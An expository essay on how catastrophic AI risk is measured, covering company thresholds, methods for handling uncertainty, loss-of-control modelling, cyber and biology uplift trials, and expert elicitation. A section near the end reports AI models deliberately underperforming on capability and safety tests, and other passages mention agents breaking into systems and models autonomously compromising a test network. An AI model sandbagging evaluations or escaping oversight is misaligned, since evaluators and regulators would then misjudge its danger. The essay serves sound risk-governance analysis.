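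Some revisions had practical reasons. In 2024 Anthropic lengthened the interval between full rounds of testing from three months to six, because the shorter interval had led its staff to test frequently at the expense of quality. It also admitted that it had finished its latest round three days late, and that in one field its tests were not designed to establish the safety margin it had promised. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) promised stronger requirements for what "sufficiently minimize" means in practice. OpenAI was rewriting the framework again before Astra's release because, Constantin reports, it no longer fitted the company's systems.

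The history of Anthropic's threshold for AI research is more troubling. An earlier version applied to models that could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. On February 10, 2026, Anthropic concluded that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not reached this level, but admitted that ruling it out was getting harder and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". Two weeks later, it replaced the whole policy. The current policy has no threshold at that level. Its threshold for AI research applies when models could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or when AI has probably helped to double the pace of progress. In July, Anthropic clarified that even a dramatic contribution from AI would not count as a doubling if other factors slowed progress and the overall pace stayed the same. Anthropic intends this threshold for runaway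 acceleration and has a separate one for sabotage. But it gave up the earlier threshold just as its models were getting close to it, as critics of self-imposed rules would expect.

Numerical limits would not solve this problem. A company that set its own limit at a 1% chance of serious harm could raise it to 2%, or find reasons to lower its risk estimate. The weakness is that companies set and apply their own rules, and both Anthropic and OpenAI now want more outside control. In its policy, Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and which of those arguments are adequate. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that OpenAI has called for common capability thresholds, which no developer could cross without first demonstrating sufficient safeguards. That would stop a company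 from moving a threshold on its own, but someone would still have to decide which safeguards are sufficient.

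## The case against relying on single probabilities

Some specialists think nobody can honestly give a single probability for the gravest harms from AI, though whoever decides which safeguards are sufficient will want to know how likely those harms are. There are no past AI catastrophes to count, experts have not agreed on a list of what could happen, and a percentage can make a guess sound like a measurement.

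### Randomness and ignorance

"P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the probability that AI will cause an apocalypse. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026), a brief from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, illustrates what is wrong with it using a six-sided die. Someone has seen only three of the sides, one with a star and two blank, and has to say how likely a star is on the next roll.

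One side in six certainly has a star, so the evidence supports a star to degree 1/6, which Lohn calls *Belief*. Two sides certainly have none, so at most four do, and the *Plausibility* of a star is 4/6. Someone who assumes that the hidden sides resemble the visible ones would give a probability of 1/3, which is reasonable but doesn't show that half the die is unknown.

Probability handles randomness well, but Lohn thinks most of the uncertainty about AI catastrophes comes from ignorance. He mentions evidence that models keep up a deception 85% of the time. That figure describes randomness, but experts still don't know when a model would start to deceive people or how society would respond.

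Lohn suggests that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that a catastrophe will happen ($C$), their certainty that it won't ($N$), and their ignorance ($I$). Belief is $C$ and Plausibility is $C + I$. He calculates the probability from the first two:

$$p = \frac{C}{C+N}$$

Two experts who both say 25% might have very different amounts of evidence. Written as belief, disbelief and uncertainty, one estimate might be [0.25, 0.75, 0] and the other [0.001, 0.003, 0.996]. The first expert claims to know everything relevant and to be unsure only because the outcome depends on chance, while the second has almost no evidence either way. A regulator might reasonably respond to the first estimate with safeguards and to the second with research.

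When ignorance is this high, small changes to the inputs or the formula can change the probability a lot. If the second expert raised $C$ from 0.001 to 0.003, the probability would rise from 25% to 50%. Splitting the ignorance equally between the two outcomes, instead of in proportion to the evidence, would also give about 50%. A very ignorant expert's probability therefore depends heavily on a mathematical convention, which supports Lohn's case for asking about the ignorance directly.

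### Combining experts who disagree

Lohn also explains three ways to combine experts' answers, including *Yager's rule* and *Dempster's rule*. Suppose one expert assigns 15% to a catastrophe and 85% to no catastrophe, while another assigns 20% and 80%. Multiplying their figures gives 0.03 for agreement on a catastrophe, 0.68 for agreement on no catastrophe, and 0.29 for conflict. Yager's rule adds the conflict to ignorance, so Belief in a catastrophe is 3% and Plausibility is 32%. Dempster's rule discards the conflict and scales up the rest, so Belief and Plausibility are both 4.2%.

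Both rules assume that the experts have independent evidence. If they have read the same articles, *logarithmic pooling* is more suitable. With two equally trusted experts, it multiplies the square roots of their probabilities for each outcome and rescales the results to add up to one. The answer lies between the two opinions.

The table shows the range from Belief to Plausibility for these two experts. The last column gives the remaining 85% and 80%, about which they are ignorant.

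| Method | The rest is certainty of no catastrophe | The rest is ignorance |
|---|---|---|
| Yager's rule | 3% to 32% | 32% to 100% |
| Dempster's rule | 4.2% | 32% to 100% |
| Logarithmic pooling | 17.4% | 17.4% to 100% |

Belief in a catastrophe rises to 32% in the last column because each expert adds some evidence for one and neither has any against it. The result therefore depends as much on what the experts meant by the remainder as on the percentages they gave.

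These methods can give badly wrong results. In a well-known example, one doctor is 99% sure that a patient has meningitis and another is 99% sure of concussion, but each allows a 1% chance of a tumour. Dempster's rule discards the conflict between them, which makes a tumour certain. Yager's rule would instead count the conflict as ignorance, leaving the diagnosis almost entirely open.

Lohn names other tools without working through them. A *probability box* sets upper and lower limits on each of a range of probabilities. For instance, it might put the chance of losing over $1 billion between 2% and 20%. *Possibility theory* rates how possible each outcome is, without requiring the ratings to add up to one. *Fuzzy sets* let an event belong partly to a vague category such as "severe". *Convex models* set bounds on unknown quantities without treating any value within those bounds as more likely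 than another.

He concedes that Belief and Plausibility are still "attempts to quantify the unknowable", and that analysts have more practice with probabilities. He advises policymakers to keep asking experts for a probability, but also to ask how strong the evidence is for the catastrophe and how strong it is against it.

### Guessed odds of extinction

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, object more strongly. Car insurers can justify their estimates with records of similar drivers, but no past event is much like extinction caused by AI. Astronomers have never observed a catastrophic asteroid impact, yet they can estimate its probability from thousands of small impacts and the physics that connects them to large ones. Nobody has a comparable theory for AI, so the estimates rest on personal judgements, which Narayanan and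 Kapoor call "feelings dressed up as numbers".

These judgements differ widely. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, even after participants had spent months trying to persuade each other, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the median forecasting specialist put it at 0.38%. A quarter of the AI experts said 12% or more, and another quarter said 0.25% or less.

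Good track records would not show which forecasters are right about extinction risk. Suppose one forecaster always gives the true probability, and another does the same but never goes below 1%. Narayanan and Kapoor calculate that it would take around 100 million forecasts to show, on a common scoring rule, that the first is better. Yet the difference could matter for policy, because a government might restrict a whole industry over a 1% chance of extinction but ignore a one-in-a-million chance.

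Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that a government that limits people's freedom owes them a justification, and that a percentage without a method behind it can't provide one. They prefer policies that would help across a range of estimates, even if the risk turned out to be negligible. A reader fairly objected below the essay that the risk could also be high, so policies should work in that case too. Narayanan and Kapoor put the burden of proof on those who want restrictions, but this is a political choice that doesn't follow from the weakness of the forecasts. They also predict that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk, which is itself a forecast about an unprecedented situation.

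### Who measures, and who sets the limit

Companies that avoid probabilities still need some way to measure risk. *Measurement Challenges in AI Catastrophic Risk Governance and Safety Frameworks* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) treats a safety framework as an instrument for measuring catastrophic risk, which nobody can observe directly. A good instrument has to be valid, meaning it measures what it is supposed to, and reliable, meaning different assessors get the same result.

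Kasirzadeh found six problems in the first version of Anthropic's policy, from 2023. The policy gave thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage as examples of a catastrophe, without rigorously justifying these figures. It considered models one at a time, although models that are safe alone might be dangerous together, and it left out harms to which a model contributes indirectly. Its higher safety levels were open-ended, its adversarial tests had inherent limits, and nobody was clearly accountable if Anthropic assigned a model too low a level. Anthropic has since replaced that policy, but most of these problems, including the focus on single models, would also affect a risk estimate.

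In *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025), Khlaaf and Myers West of the AI Now Institute are more concerned with who decides how much risk is acceptable. They draw on Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of nuclear risk analysis, who thought that in a democracy technologists should measure risks and leave society to decide which to accept. They argue that AI companies and safety organisations now do both. They say these groups use an arms race with China and speculative talk of extinction to justify weaker standards for military AI than engineers have long applied to other dangerous systems.

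Khlaaf and Myers West accept the use of numbers. They treat nuclear power as a good precedent and cite Starr's proposal that its risk should not exceed one death a year per 10,000 people. A supporter of quantification could agree with them that elected bodies should set the limit. Their argument is strongest for AI in weapons or power stations, where safety limits already exist, and weaker for criminals' use of a general-purpose model, where no established limit exists to defend.

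### Models of specific attacks

Doubts about extinction forecasts do not automatically apply to a model of ransom attacks. Lohn accepts that hacking is common enough to provide useful statistics, and that analysts can break an attack into a chain of events. Methods designed to handle randomness often suit hacking, though attackers' motives and new techniques remain uncertain.

*Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports on a workshop with 22 experts. Its co-authors include both Lohn and staff from SaferAI, so some critics and supporters of quantification work together. The paper warns that a risk model covers only the scenarios its makers selected, so its total may be a lower bound. In the ransom example, an uplift of $92 million a year was well under the limit of $200 million, but other kinds of attack could take the true total over it. Adding detail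 to a model can also create a false sense of accuracy when data are scarce.

One recommendation is to use several models built on different assumptions. Suppose one model estimates the yearly damage at $50 million and another at $500 million, but in both, vetting customers prevents more of it than better filters would. The regulator still doesn't know whether the total is acceptable, but it knows which safeguard to ask for first.

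A critic who replied to SaferAI's *Quantitative AI risk assessment* argued that if experts agree about every step of an attack but disagree about the total damage, they must disagree about how the steps fit together, and a model with one fixed structure cannot show that disagreement. For example, a profitable attack might attract many more criminals or push victims to spend more on defence. SaferAI answered that experts who estimate only the total may each be imagining a different scenario, but agreed that the biggest drawback of its models is probably that they cannot show such changes.

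### Imagining disasters and pricing them

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, take a middle position. They agree that nobody can list every catastrophe AI might cause, but think people can extend the list and put estimates on what is in it. They divide catastrophes into those that have happened, those that somebody has imagined, and those that nobody has thought of. They aim to move as many as possible from the third group to the second before they happen.

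They cite American terrorism insurance as a precedent. A federal programme gives insurers a detailed attack scenario and asks them to estimate what it would cost them. One scenario describes a kind of attack that has never happened, in which a car bomb explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta and the wind carries radioactive caesium across the city.

For AI, one team would write a story in similar detail. Carpenter and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who uses AI to choose a nerve agent and then releases it on the New York subway. A separate group of underwriters, who price insurance, would estimate the probability of the event and the losses. An agency would combine these estimates with those for past disasters, publish the results, and commission the next story. Carpenter and colleagues want the two groups to be independent so that people do not estimate the risk of stories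 they wrote themselves.

Suppose the underwriters estimate that a scenario has a one in 200 chance of happening each year and would cause a loss of $40 billion. The scenario then adds $200 million a year to the expected damage. An analyst who relied on past events, and had only a 25% chance of thinking of this scenario, would miss $150 million of that on average. A detailed scenario also shows where someone could stop the disaster, which is useful even if the probability is wrong.

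The weakness is that underwriters may never find out whether they were right. Carpenter and colleagues acknowledge this, but they model mistakes as random errors that average out, and underwriters could easily share a bias. The American programme is also only a partial precedent, since it mainly asks insurers to estimate the size of the losses. Estimating what a bomb would destroy is easier than estimating how likely somebody is to set it off. However many scenarios underwriters consider, they also cannot tell how much risk remains from disasters nobody has imagined.

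### Loss of control

The hardest case is people losing control of AI. Apollo Research's *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025) points out that policymakers have no shared understanding of "loss of control". Some researchers reserve the term for a permanent loss of human oversight, while others include temporary departures from intended behaviour. OpenAI's agents breaking into Hugging Face might count only under the broader meaning.

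Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026) conclude in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* that every stage of quantitative modelling fails for loss of control. There is no agreed way to divide the event into steps, no such catastrophe has happened, and tests of a model's tendency to misbehave are still immature. One co-author works at SaferAI, which says in its replies to *Quantitative AI risk assessment* that its own approach to loss of control is "more qualitative in nature".

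Carlucci and colleagues instead studied how an AI company supervises models that write its code. They asked who can give which orders, what information those people receive, and whether an order could come too late. In public documents, they found a named person or body with authority to expand a model's use before a review, but none with authority to cut it back. They also questioned whether monitoring with a 30-minute delay is fast enough for AI agents. A company could fix such problems without knowing any probabilities. But the method cannot show whether the remaining risk is tolerable, and other analysts might list different problems.

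Some people have calculated a probability anyway. A risk assessment posted online in June 2026 put the chance of losing control of advanced AI by 2070 at 12.8%, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. It lists six threats, and multiplies the probability of each by the probabilities that the barriers against it fail. For a model that deceives its developers, the barriers are training it to accept correction, monitoring it, and giving it the intended goals:

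$$0.20 \times 0.60 \times 0.50 \times 0.45 = 0.027$$

The results for all six threats add up to about 12.4%, and a simulation that varies the inputs gives 12.8%.

The inputs are mostly inferences from surveys, books and reports. For example, the 18% chance of an AI system seeking power is based on a survey in which the median answer for extinction was 5%. For many of the barriers, the assessment acknowledges that its figures do not appear in its sources. It presents its agreement with expert estimates as reassuring, although many of its inputs come from the same experts.

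The narrow interval is misleading too. The simulation varies each input independently, so guesses that are too high tend to cancel out guesses that are too low. But experts who share an outlook may be wrong in the same direction. The total is about 4% if every input is at the bottom of its stated range and about 30% if every input is at the top.

In *‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates estimated a probability of about 1.6% for a catastrophe from out-of-control AI, and warned that averages like this can mislead. Suppose a catastrophe takes three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 1% or 50%. The average risk is about 1.7%, but in seven of the eight possible combinations it is 0.25% or less. The average is still the right figure for calculating expected deaths, but it doesn't show that most of the risk comes from the one combination in which all three steps have a 50% probability.

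Numbers can also help without producing a probability of catastrophe. EleutherAI, a research group, has modelled a contest between cooperative and uncooperative AI systems, partly to find out which unknowns matter most. *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control* (2026) scores 13 frontier models on warning signs in their behaviour. The scores correlated strongly with how often the models failed in contained simulations (0.84, where 1 is the maximum). They may indicate which models need closer supervision, but they don't measure how often a failure outside the laboratory would become a disaster.

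### Do decisions imply probabilities anyway?

Supporters of quantification reply that regulators can't avoid probabilities. Suppose a safeguard costs $20 million a year and would halve the yearly chance of a disaster that does $1 billion of damage. The safeguard pays for itself if that chance would otherwise be above 4%. A regulator who requires it because its expected benefits exceed its cost is acting as if the chance is above 4%, even if no one has written down an estimate.

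This is true, but it doesn't show that the regulator needs a single probability. The regulator only has to judge whether the chance is above 4%, so it doesn't matter whether the true figure is 6% or 30%. It might also require the safeguard for other reasons, for instance because it gives extra weight to avoiding the worst outcomes.

The second reply is that a wide interval can express ignorance, which *imprecise probability* does formally by using a range of probabilities in place of one. If the range is 5% to 20%, the safeguard is worth its cost throughout, and the regulator doesn't need a better estimate. If the range is 0.1% to 10%, the regulator needs another way to choose, and could pick the option whose worst mistake is smaller. Requiring the safeguard would waste $19.5 million a year if the chance were 0.1%, while not requiring it would lose an expected $30 million a year if the chance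 were 10%, so the regulator would require it.

Rules like this are useful under *deep uncertainty*, when experts cannot agree on the probabilities or even on how to model the problem. But somebody still has to choose the ends of the range, and the June assessment shows how easily the range can be too narrow. Lohn's Belief and Plausibility have the same problem.

The reply works well for ransom attacks, where past cases put some limits on the range. For loss of control, it works better for cheap measures than for expensive ones. Naming someone with the authority to withdraw a model costs almost nothing, so it is worthwhile even if the risk is tiny. Halting the training of all frontier models would be enormously expensive, and the case for it could depend on whether the risk was closer to 4% or 30%.

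## Whether test scores show how much harm a model could do

Risk models and capability thresholds both rely on tests of what an AI model can do under controlled conditions to infer what people could do with it elsewhere. This inference holds only if the model is as able in realistic conditions as it was in the test. The model also has to help real attackers do something they could not easily do already, and that help has to lead to damage that nothing else prevents.

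Each step in the inference from test scores to harm can fail. A model may have seen the answers during training, or it may solve puzzles well but be unable to navigate a large network. It may be best at tasks that skilled criminals already find easy. Or it may help them break into twice as many companies, but most of those companies may restore their files from backups and pay no ransom.

In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) built risk models of nine cyberattack scenarios. They acknowledge that no objective data connect a score on a benchmark (a fixed set of test tasks) to an increase in any factor in these models. They asked experts to make that connection, and the experts' reasons reveal weaknesses in it.

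### What experts made of hacking scores

Murray and colleagues used two benchmarks as *risk indicators*, measurable evidence about the quantities in a risk model. Cybench consists of 40 puzzles from hacking competitions. BountyBench uses real software flaws that people were rewarded for reporting. Nine security specialists considered a ransom attack on a small or medium-sized company. For each step of the attack, they estimated how much an AI model would help if it could solve a certain task, and then if it could solve a harder one.

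As the tasks got harder, the estimates rose faster for steps linked to BountyBench than for steps linked to Cybench. Murray and colleagues could not tell why. BountyBench's real flaws may be closer to what attackers deal with. The five BountyBench tasks that the experts saw may also have covered a wider range of difficulty, since the best AI agent at the time found only 12.5% of BountyBench's flaws, while the best model solved about half of Cybench. The two benchmarks were also linked to different steps, BountyBench mostly to breaking into software and Cybench to cryptography and the inventive use of tools, so AI might help more with the first kind of step, whichever test measures it. Asking the same experts to judge the same step using both benchmarks would help to separate these explanations.

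The experts also doubted that some tasks had much to do with the step they were estimating. Many found it hard to infer from a hacking test whether a model would be good at negotiating a ransom. A few years ago, a model that was better at code was usually better at writing too, but some of the experts thought this was less true now that developers concentrate on training models in technical subjects. For the step of breaking in, one task about web servers seemed more relevant than some harder tasks. A model that progressed from solving that task to solving the harder ones would get a higher score without necessarily becoming more useful to an attacker at that step.

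Some obstacles have little to do with technical skill. Many ransomware attackers rent their software from a larger gang, which chooses its partners. The LockBit gang asked newcomers for a deposit of one bitcoin. Some experts thought getting accepted was harder than learning to hack. Murray and colleagues also had an AI model play five security professionals, and it produced similar objections, for example that a small company's revenue limits what it can pay. The model's objections are weaker evidence, because it may have been repeating what specialists had already written.

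Even the ranking of tasks by difficulty was rough. One OpenAI agent solved five BountyBench tasks, which ranked 3rd, 5th, 29th, 35th and 41st out of 47, counting from the easiest. To give the agent a single ability level, Murray and colleagues treated it as able to solve the 14 easiest tasks and nothing harder.

### When every model gets full marks

In May 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved 12.5% of Cybench's challenges. By April 2026, two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview, had solved every challenge Anthropic gave them on every attempt, and the company considered the benchmark *saturated*, meaning that scores could not rise further. In 2025, Murray and colleagues had included this level of ability in their risk models as a hypothetical future.

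A risk model that relies on Cybench now has to produce the same estimate for both of these Anthropic models, even though they are not equally capable. In the AI Security Institute's simulated takeover of a company network, Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 of the 32 steps and Mythos Preview completed an average of 22.

Saturation had already confused the public debate. Some people argued that Mythos Preview was no better at hacking than OpenAI's GPT-5.5, partly because both models scored close to the maximum on the tests these people looked at. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about 15 benchmarks, including newer and harder ones, and found Mythos Preview about seven months ahead of the earlier trend and GPT-5.5 only two or three. Less than three months later, Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, one of those newer benchmarks.

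*BountyBench* (2025) reported best scores of 12.5% for finding flaws, 67.5% for exploiting them and 90% for repairing them, so the repair tasks were nearly saturated from the start. Stanford AIMS Lab's *BountyBench* page lists only ten AI agents, with results for 28% of the possible combinations of agent and task. These results are too few to show whether the strongest models of 2026 have saturated the finding and exploiting tasks. A benchmark can therefore lose its value as a risk indicator if nobody keeps testing new models on it.

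Replacing a benchmark is slow because the experts have to redo their estimates. For the ransom attack alone, each expert had to make 50 estimates in each of two rounds, which took weeks or months. Murray and colleagues approached 43 specialists to find the nine who took part. If models master a new benchmark as quickly as they mastered ExploitBench, the estimates could be out of date soon after the experts finish them.

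### What simulated networks add

Most benchmark tasks test one skill, but a real attacker has to find a way in, steal passwords, move between computers and avoid being caught. A *cyber range*, a simulated network of many computers, tests whether a model can do several of these in sequence. The AI Security Institute deliberately put weaknesses in its first ranges. Its newest range, Zero Energy, imitates a company doing sensitive research and has stronger protection and no planted route in.

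The AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models took over a well-protected network without human help in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 76%, only four points behind the leading model, on Vals AI's *CyberBench* (2026), a test of finding and repairing flaws. Its good score there evidently did not mean it could take over such a network.

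GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, according to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026). This is strong evidence of a high success rate, but the true rate could still be well below 100%. A model with a true rate of 78% would have about a one in 20 chance of succeeding 12 times in a row.

Tests on cyber ranges also show how much time and money an attack takes. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* (2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra. At that price, money would hardly limit how often a criminal group could try. Such figures are useful for a risk model, which has to estimate the number of attempts as well as their chance of success.

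It is still hard to say how the models would do against a real company. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and no security team was watching the network. One of the usual Windows protections was off, and a set-up mistake let the models reach internal computers more easily than intended. But the institute thinks that larger budgets, better tools or a human guide could improve the results. It did not measure how much the models would help a human attacker. Help Net Security reports that an official at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre warned against taking the test as proof that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organisation.

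Future cyber ranges could include opponents. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2026) added AI defenders that strengthened the network, looked for intruders and responded to them, and attackers succeeded much less often. A model's score on such a range depends on the defender as well as the model, so it could fall because the defence improved.

### Biology: good answers and failed experiments

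AI models have outscored specialists on written biology tests for some time. The Virology Capabilities Test has questions about how to solve laboratory problems. In 2025, OpenAI's o3 answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, while expert virologists averaged 22.1% on questions in their own fields.

Beginners benefit from this knowledge when the task is also written. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer. Novices with AI models were about four times as accurate as those without, and beat experts on three of the four sets that had expert scores. But they did worse than the models did alone, so they evidently didn't make full use of the models' ability.

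Much less of the models' test performance carried over to laboratory work. Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, randomly assigned 153 novices to work with or without AI on tasks resembling parts of a virus laboratory's work. They estimated that AI multiplied the chance of success by 1.42, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62, so the difference was not statistically significant. A smaller trial by Romero-Severson and colleagues (2025), in which ten people did a routine exercise with bacteria, also found a slight benefit that could have been due to chance.

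These results do not show that AI gives no help. If one in ten people would succeed without AI, the range in the larger trial is compatible with about 7% to 26% succeeding with it. Small improvements can also compound over a long project. If a project has five independent steps and AI raises the chance of completing each from 50% to 71% (about 1.42 times as high), the chance of completing all five rises from 3% to 18%.

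Written tests and laboratory work give such different results for several reasons. A test question supplies the relevant facts, while someone at a bench has to notice that something is wrong and describe it. Much laboratory skill is *tacit knowledge*, which people learn by practice and find hard to put into words. In both trials, wrong answers from the AI models sometimes delayed novices, who had too little experience to recognise the errors. People with some training might do better, but neither trial included them.

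Other trials have tested written plans. In a 2025 trial by Anthropic, people with Claude Opus 4 scored 2.53 times as high as a group without it. Anthropic had set a fivefold increase as its sign of significant risk, but the group without AI scored 25%, so even a perfect score of 100% would have been only a fourfold increase. In a trial of Mythos Preview, Anthropic tested 33 biologists with PhD-level expertise. Those with AI scored 64% on average, compared with 37% for those with only the internet, but the graders considered none of the plans fully workable.

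*A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the largest trials so far, which Amazon ran on an unreleased model. The 527 participants, who had little or no scientific training in the relevant field, wrote plans for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group used only public sources such as a search engine, one used the AI model, and one wrote a plan without the model and revised it with the model the next day. Experts graded the plans without knowing who had used AI. Amazon counted an improvement as material only if it was statistically significant, was at least a tenth of the grading scale, and appeared both in plans written with the model and in plans revised with it.

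Only the radiological plans met this standard. The biological plans showed no material improvement, and the more sceptical of two panels gave the biological plans written with AI an average 2.6% chance of causing mass casualties. Amazon then added safeguards, and in a second test the model no longer exceeded the limits.

The quality of the model's instructions did not predict how much they helped. Graders rated the instructions as expert-level in 69% of the chemical plans and 68% of the radiological ones, but only the radiological plans improved materially. This may be because people planning a chemical attack could find equally useful information without AI. Nobody carried out any of the plans, so the estimates of success are only the experts' judgements.

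### When a model does less than its best

All of these tests depend on the model trying to do well. Van der Weij and colleagues reported in 2024 that AI models can deliberately underperform on tests for dangerous abilities. In November 2026, OpenAI found that one of its models had covertly underperformed on safety research tasks.

Tests of hacking and biology are safety work too. If a model recognised such a test and did less than its best, its score would understate what it can do. Neither finding shows that the models in the tests described above did this.

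Suppose a model could score 64% on a hacking test but holds back and scores 40%. A company that requires more safeguards for scores above 50% would wrongly conclude that the model didn't need them. Criminals might get more out of the model than the testers did, because they would not describe their work as safety research.

Repeating the test would not solve the problem, because more attempts reduce only random error, and a model that always holds back scores too low every time. Experts who base their estimates on that score could agree closely on a risk estimate that is much too low. Comparisons between models would also be less reliable, because a new model that held back could look no more dangerous than an old one that didn't, even if it was.

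Testers could give a model the same task under different descriptions, for example once as safety research and once as ordinary programming. A gap between the scores would be a warning, and the higher score would be the safer one to use. But if the model recognised the task as a test under every description, the scores might not differ. A score can also be too high, as OpenAI suspected of Astra's result on ExploitBench. In both cases, testers need to read the model's work as well as count its successes.

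### Evidence that would connect scores to harm

For hacking, the most direct evidence would come from an experiment in which people of known skill, randomly assigned to work with or without AI, tried to break into copies of ordinary company networks with defenders on duty. Repeating this with several models would show whether those with higher benchmark scores helped people succeed more often. Murray and colleagues favor such experiments but note that they are expensive, cannot realistically include the best government hackers, and only cover existing models. The AI Security Institute is well placed to run them because it has the networks and can test some models before release.

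Models have also been tested on real systems. Over two weeks, staff at the AI Security Institute used frontier models to search a trial version of their own research platform for set-up mistakes, and found a previously unknown one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. This shows that the models can find real weaknesses in a defended system, but not that an outsider would have got far enough to use them.

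Larger sets of records are hard to interpret. Epoch AI counted the serious flaws that 21 organisations disclosed after Anthropic gave selected partners access to Mythos Preview. The number was 142% above the 2025 level in April 2026 and 262% above it in May. But Anthropic had offered up to $100 million in credits for using its models, so people were searching much harder. Older models might have found many of the same flaws. In curl, a widely used and heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms.

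Measuring harm itself would require combining records from different organisations. AI companies can see some of the misuse of their models, while victims, insurers and police know more about the damage. Neither set of records shows how much of the damage would have happened without AI. A government body with access to both could compare attacks that used AI with similar ones that did not, but criminals who run open models on their own computers would leave no record with an AI company.

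In biology, regulators cannot wait for records of harm. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Biological Risks* (2026), which reports on a meeting of more than 50 experts, proposes a permanent capacity for quickly testing how much AI helps with biological tasks. One participant noted that research influencing policy in 2025 had appeared in 2024 and used models from 2022. Participants also suggested publishing the general findings of the tests and sharing sensitive details only with selected people.

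Such tests would have to use harmless laboratory work and should include people with some experience. They would also have to be large. If 10% of people succeeded without AI and 14% with it, a trial would need about 1,000 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The largest of the laboratory trials described here had 153 people in total.

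## Whether expert estimates and the totals built from them can be trusted

Before the results of the largest laboratory trial came out, 77 forecasters predicted how many of its 153 novices would complete all three main tasks. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, by Parry, Williams and colleagues, compares these predictions with the results. The median forecaster expected 12% of the novices without AI to succeed and 27% of those with it. The actual figures were 6.6% and 5.2%.

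A quantitative risk model contains dozens of estimates like these, and few people can check them. A regulator who receives the total has to ask whether the estimates are sound, whether the model combines them correctly, and whether any such total has come close to what later happened.

### How good the judgements are

Superforecasters, people with a strong record of predicting world events, came closest to the results of the laboratory trial, with median predictions of 8% without AI and 16% with it. Virologists did worst, with 30% and 40%, and biosecurity experts came in between. The ranking is uncertain, because only 17 virologists took part and the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

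Chance in the trial itself explains little of the error. The results correspond to about five successes among 76 people without AI and four among 77 with it. If the true success rate with AI had been 16%, as the superforecasters expected, there would have been only about a 0.4% chance of four successes or fewer. (The estimate by Hong and colleagues that AI made success 1.42 times as likely came from pooling the individual tasks.)

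Three months after the first survey, 65 of the forecasters learned the results and answered again. Of these, 26 lowered their estimate of the chance of a major human-caused disease outbreak in 2028, 30 kept it the same and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. The estimates also moved closer together, but the forecasters had seen each other's answers as well as the results, so their agreement isn't good evidence that they are right.

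No trial provides correct values for the ransom attack that SaferAI modelled, so Murray and colleagues could check only whether their nine specialists were consistent. Each specialist had given a best guess and the lowest and highest plausible values for each quantity. A specialist whose guess is far from the others' has reason to be less sure of it, and so to give a wider range. Murray and colleagues scored how closely each specialist followed this pattern, with 1 for a perfect match and 0 for no relationship. The scores ranged from 0.08 to 0.8 and averaged 0.38.

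A low score suggests that an expert's ranges are a poor guide to how wrong the expert's guesses might be. This matters because the risk model uses those ranges to calculate the uncertainty around its total. An expert with a high score could still be inaccurate, since all nine experts could be far from the truth.

Some answers were odd. One specialist, estimating the effect of AI on a quantity, gave a figure a third as large as the baseline without AI, and Murray and colleagues suspect that this person ignored the baseline. Another gave the same estimate however capable the AI model was supposed to be. The specialists also disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers, than about probabilities. This may be partly because probabilities, unlike these quantities, have a fixed upper limit.

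Estimates also depend on who is on the panel. In an earlier SaferAI study, two groups of specialists estimated how likely criminals would be to develop working malware with the help of AI models of various abilities. Lorenz and Fritz calculate in *Scalable Delphi* (2026) that the two groups' answers differed by an average of 16.6 percentage points. If one panel put the probability of a step at 60% and another put it at 43.4%, that difference alone would make the first panel's total 38% higher.

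### AI models as estimators

Murray and colleagues used a human panel for only one of their nine scenarios because such panels are slow and expensive. For the other eight, they prompted Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five different security professionals. A human specialist then checked the answers for implausible values.

The human experts and the AI model both made estimates for the ransom attack. The AI's probabilities were within 6% of the human ones on average and never more than 15% away, but its quantities were up to 70% lower. Low estimates of several quantities compound because the quantities are multiplied together. If the number of groups, the attempts by each and the damage per success were all half as large, the total would be an eighth as large. In places, the human experts' estimate of the increase in total risk was more than ten times the AI estimate, and nobody knows which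 was closer to the truth.

In two of the nine scenarios, the AI estimates implied that the AI models of late 2025 would make attacks less damaging overall. This was partly because the AI estimator predicted that AI tools would mislead skilled attackers or slow them down. It was also partly because the estimator often replaced lopsided ranges with narrower ones, Murray and colleagues found, which can lower the average even when there is no reason to expect less damage. Suppose that an attack has a 90% chance of costing $1 million and a 10% chance of costing $50 million, for an average of $5.9 million. Replacing this range with a narrow one around $1 million cuts the average by more than 80%.

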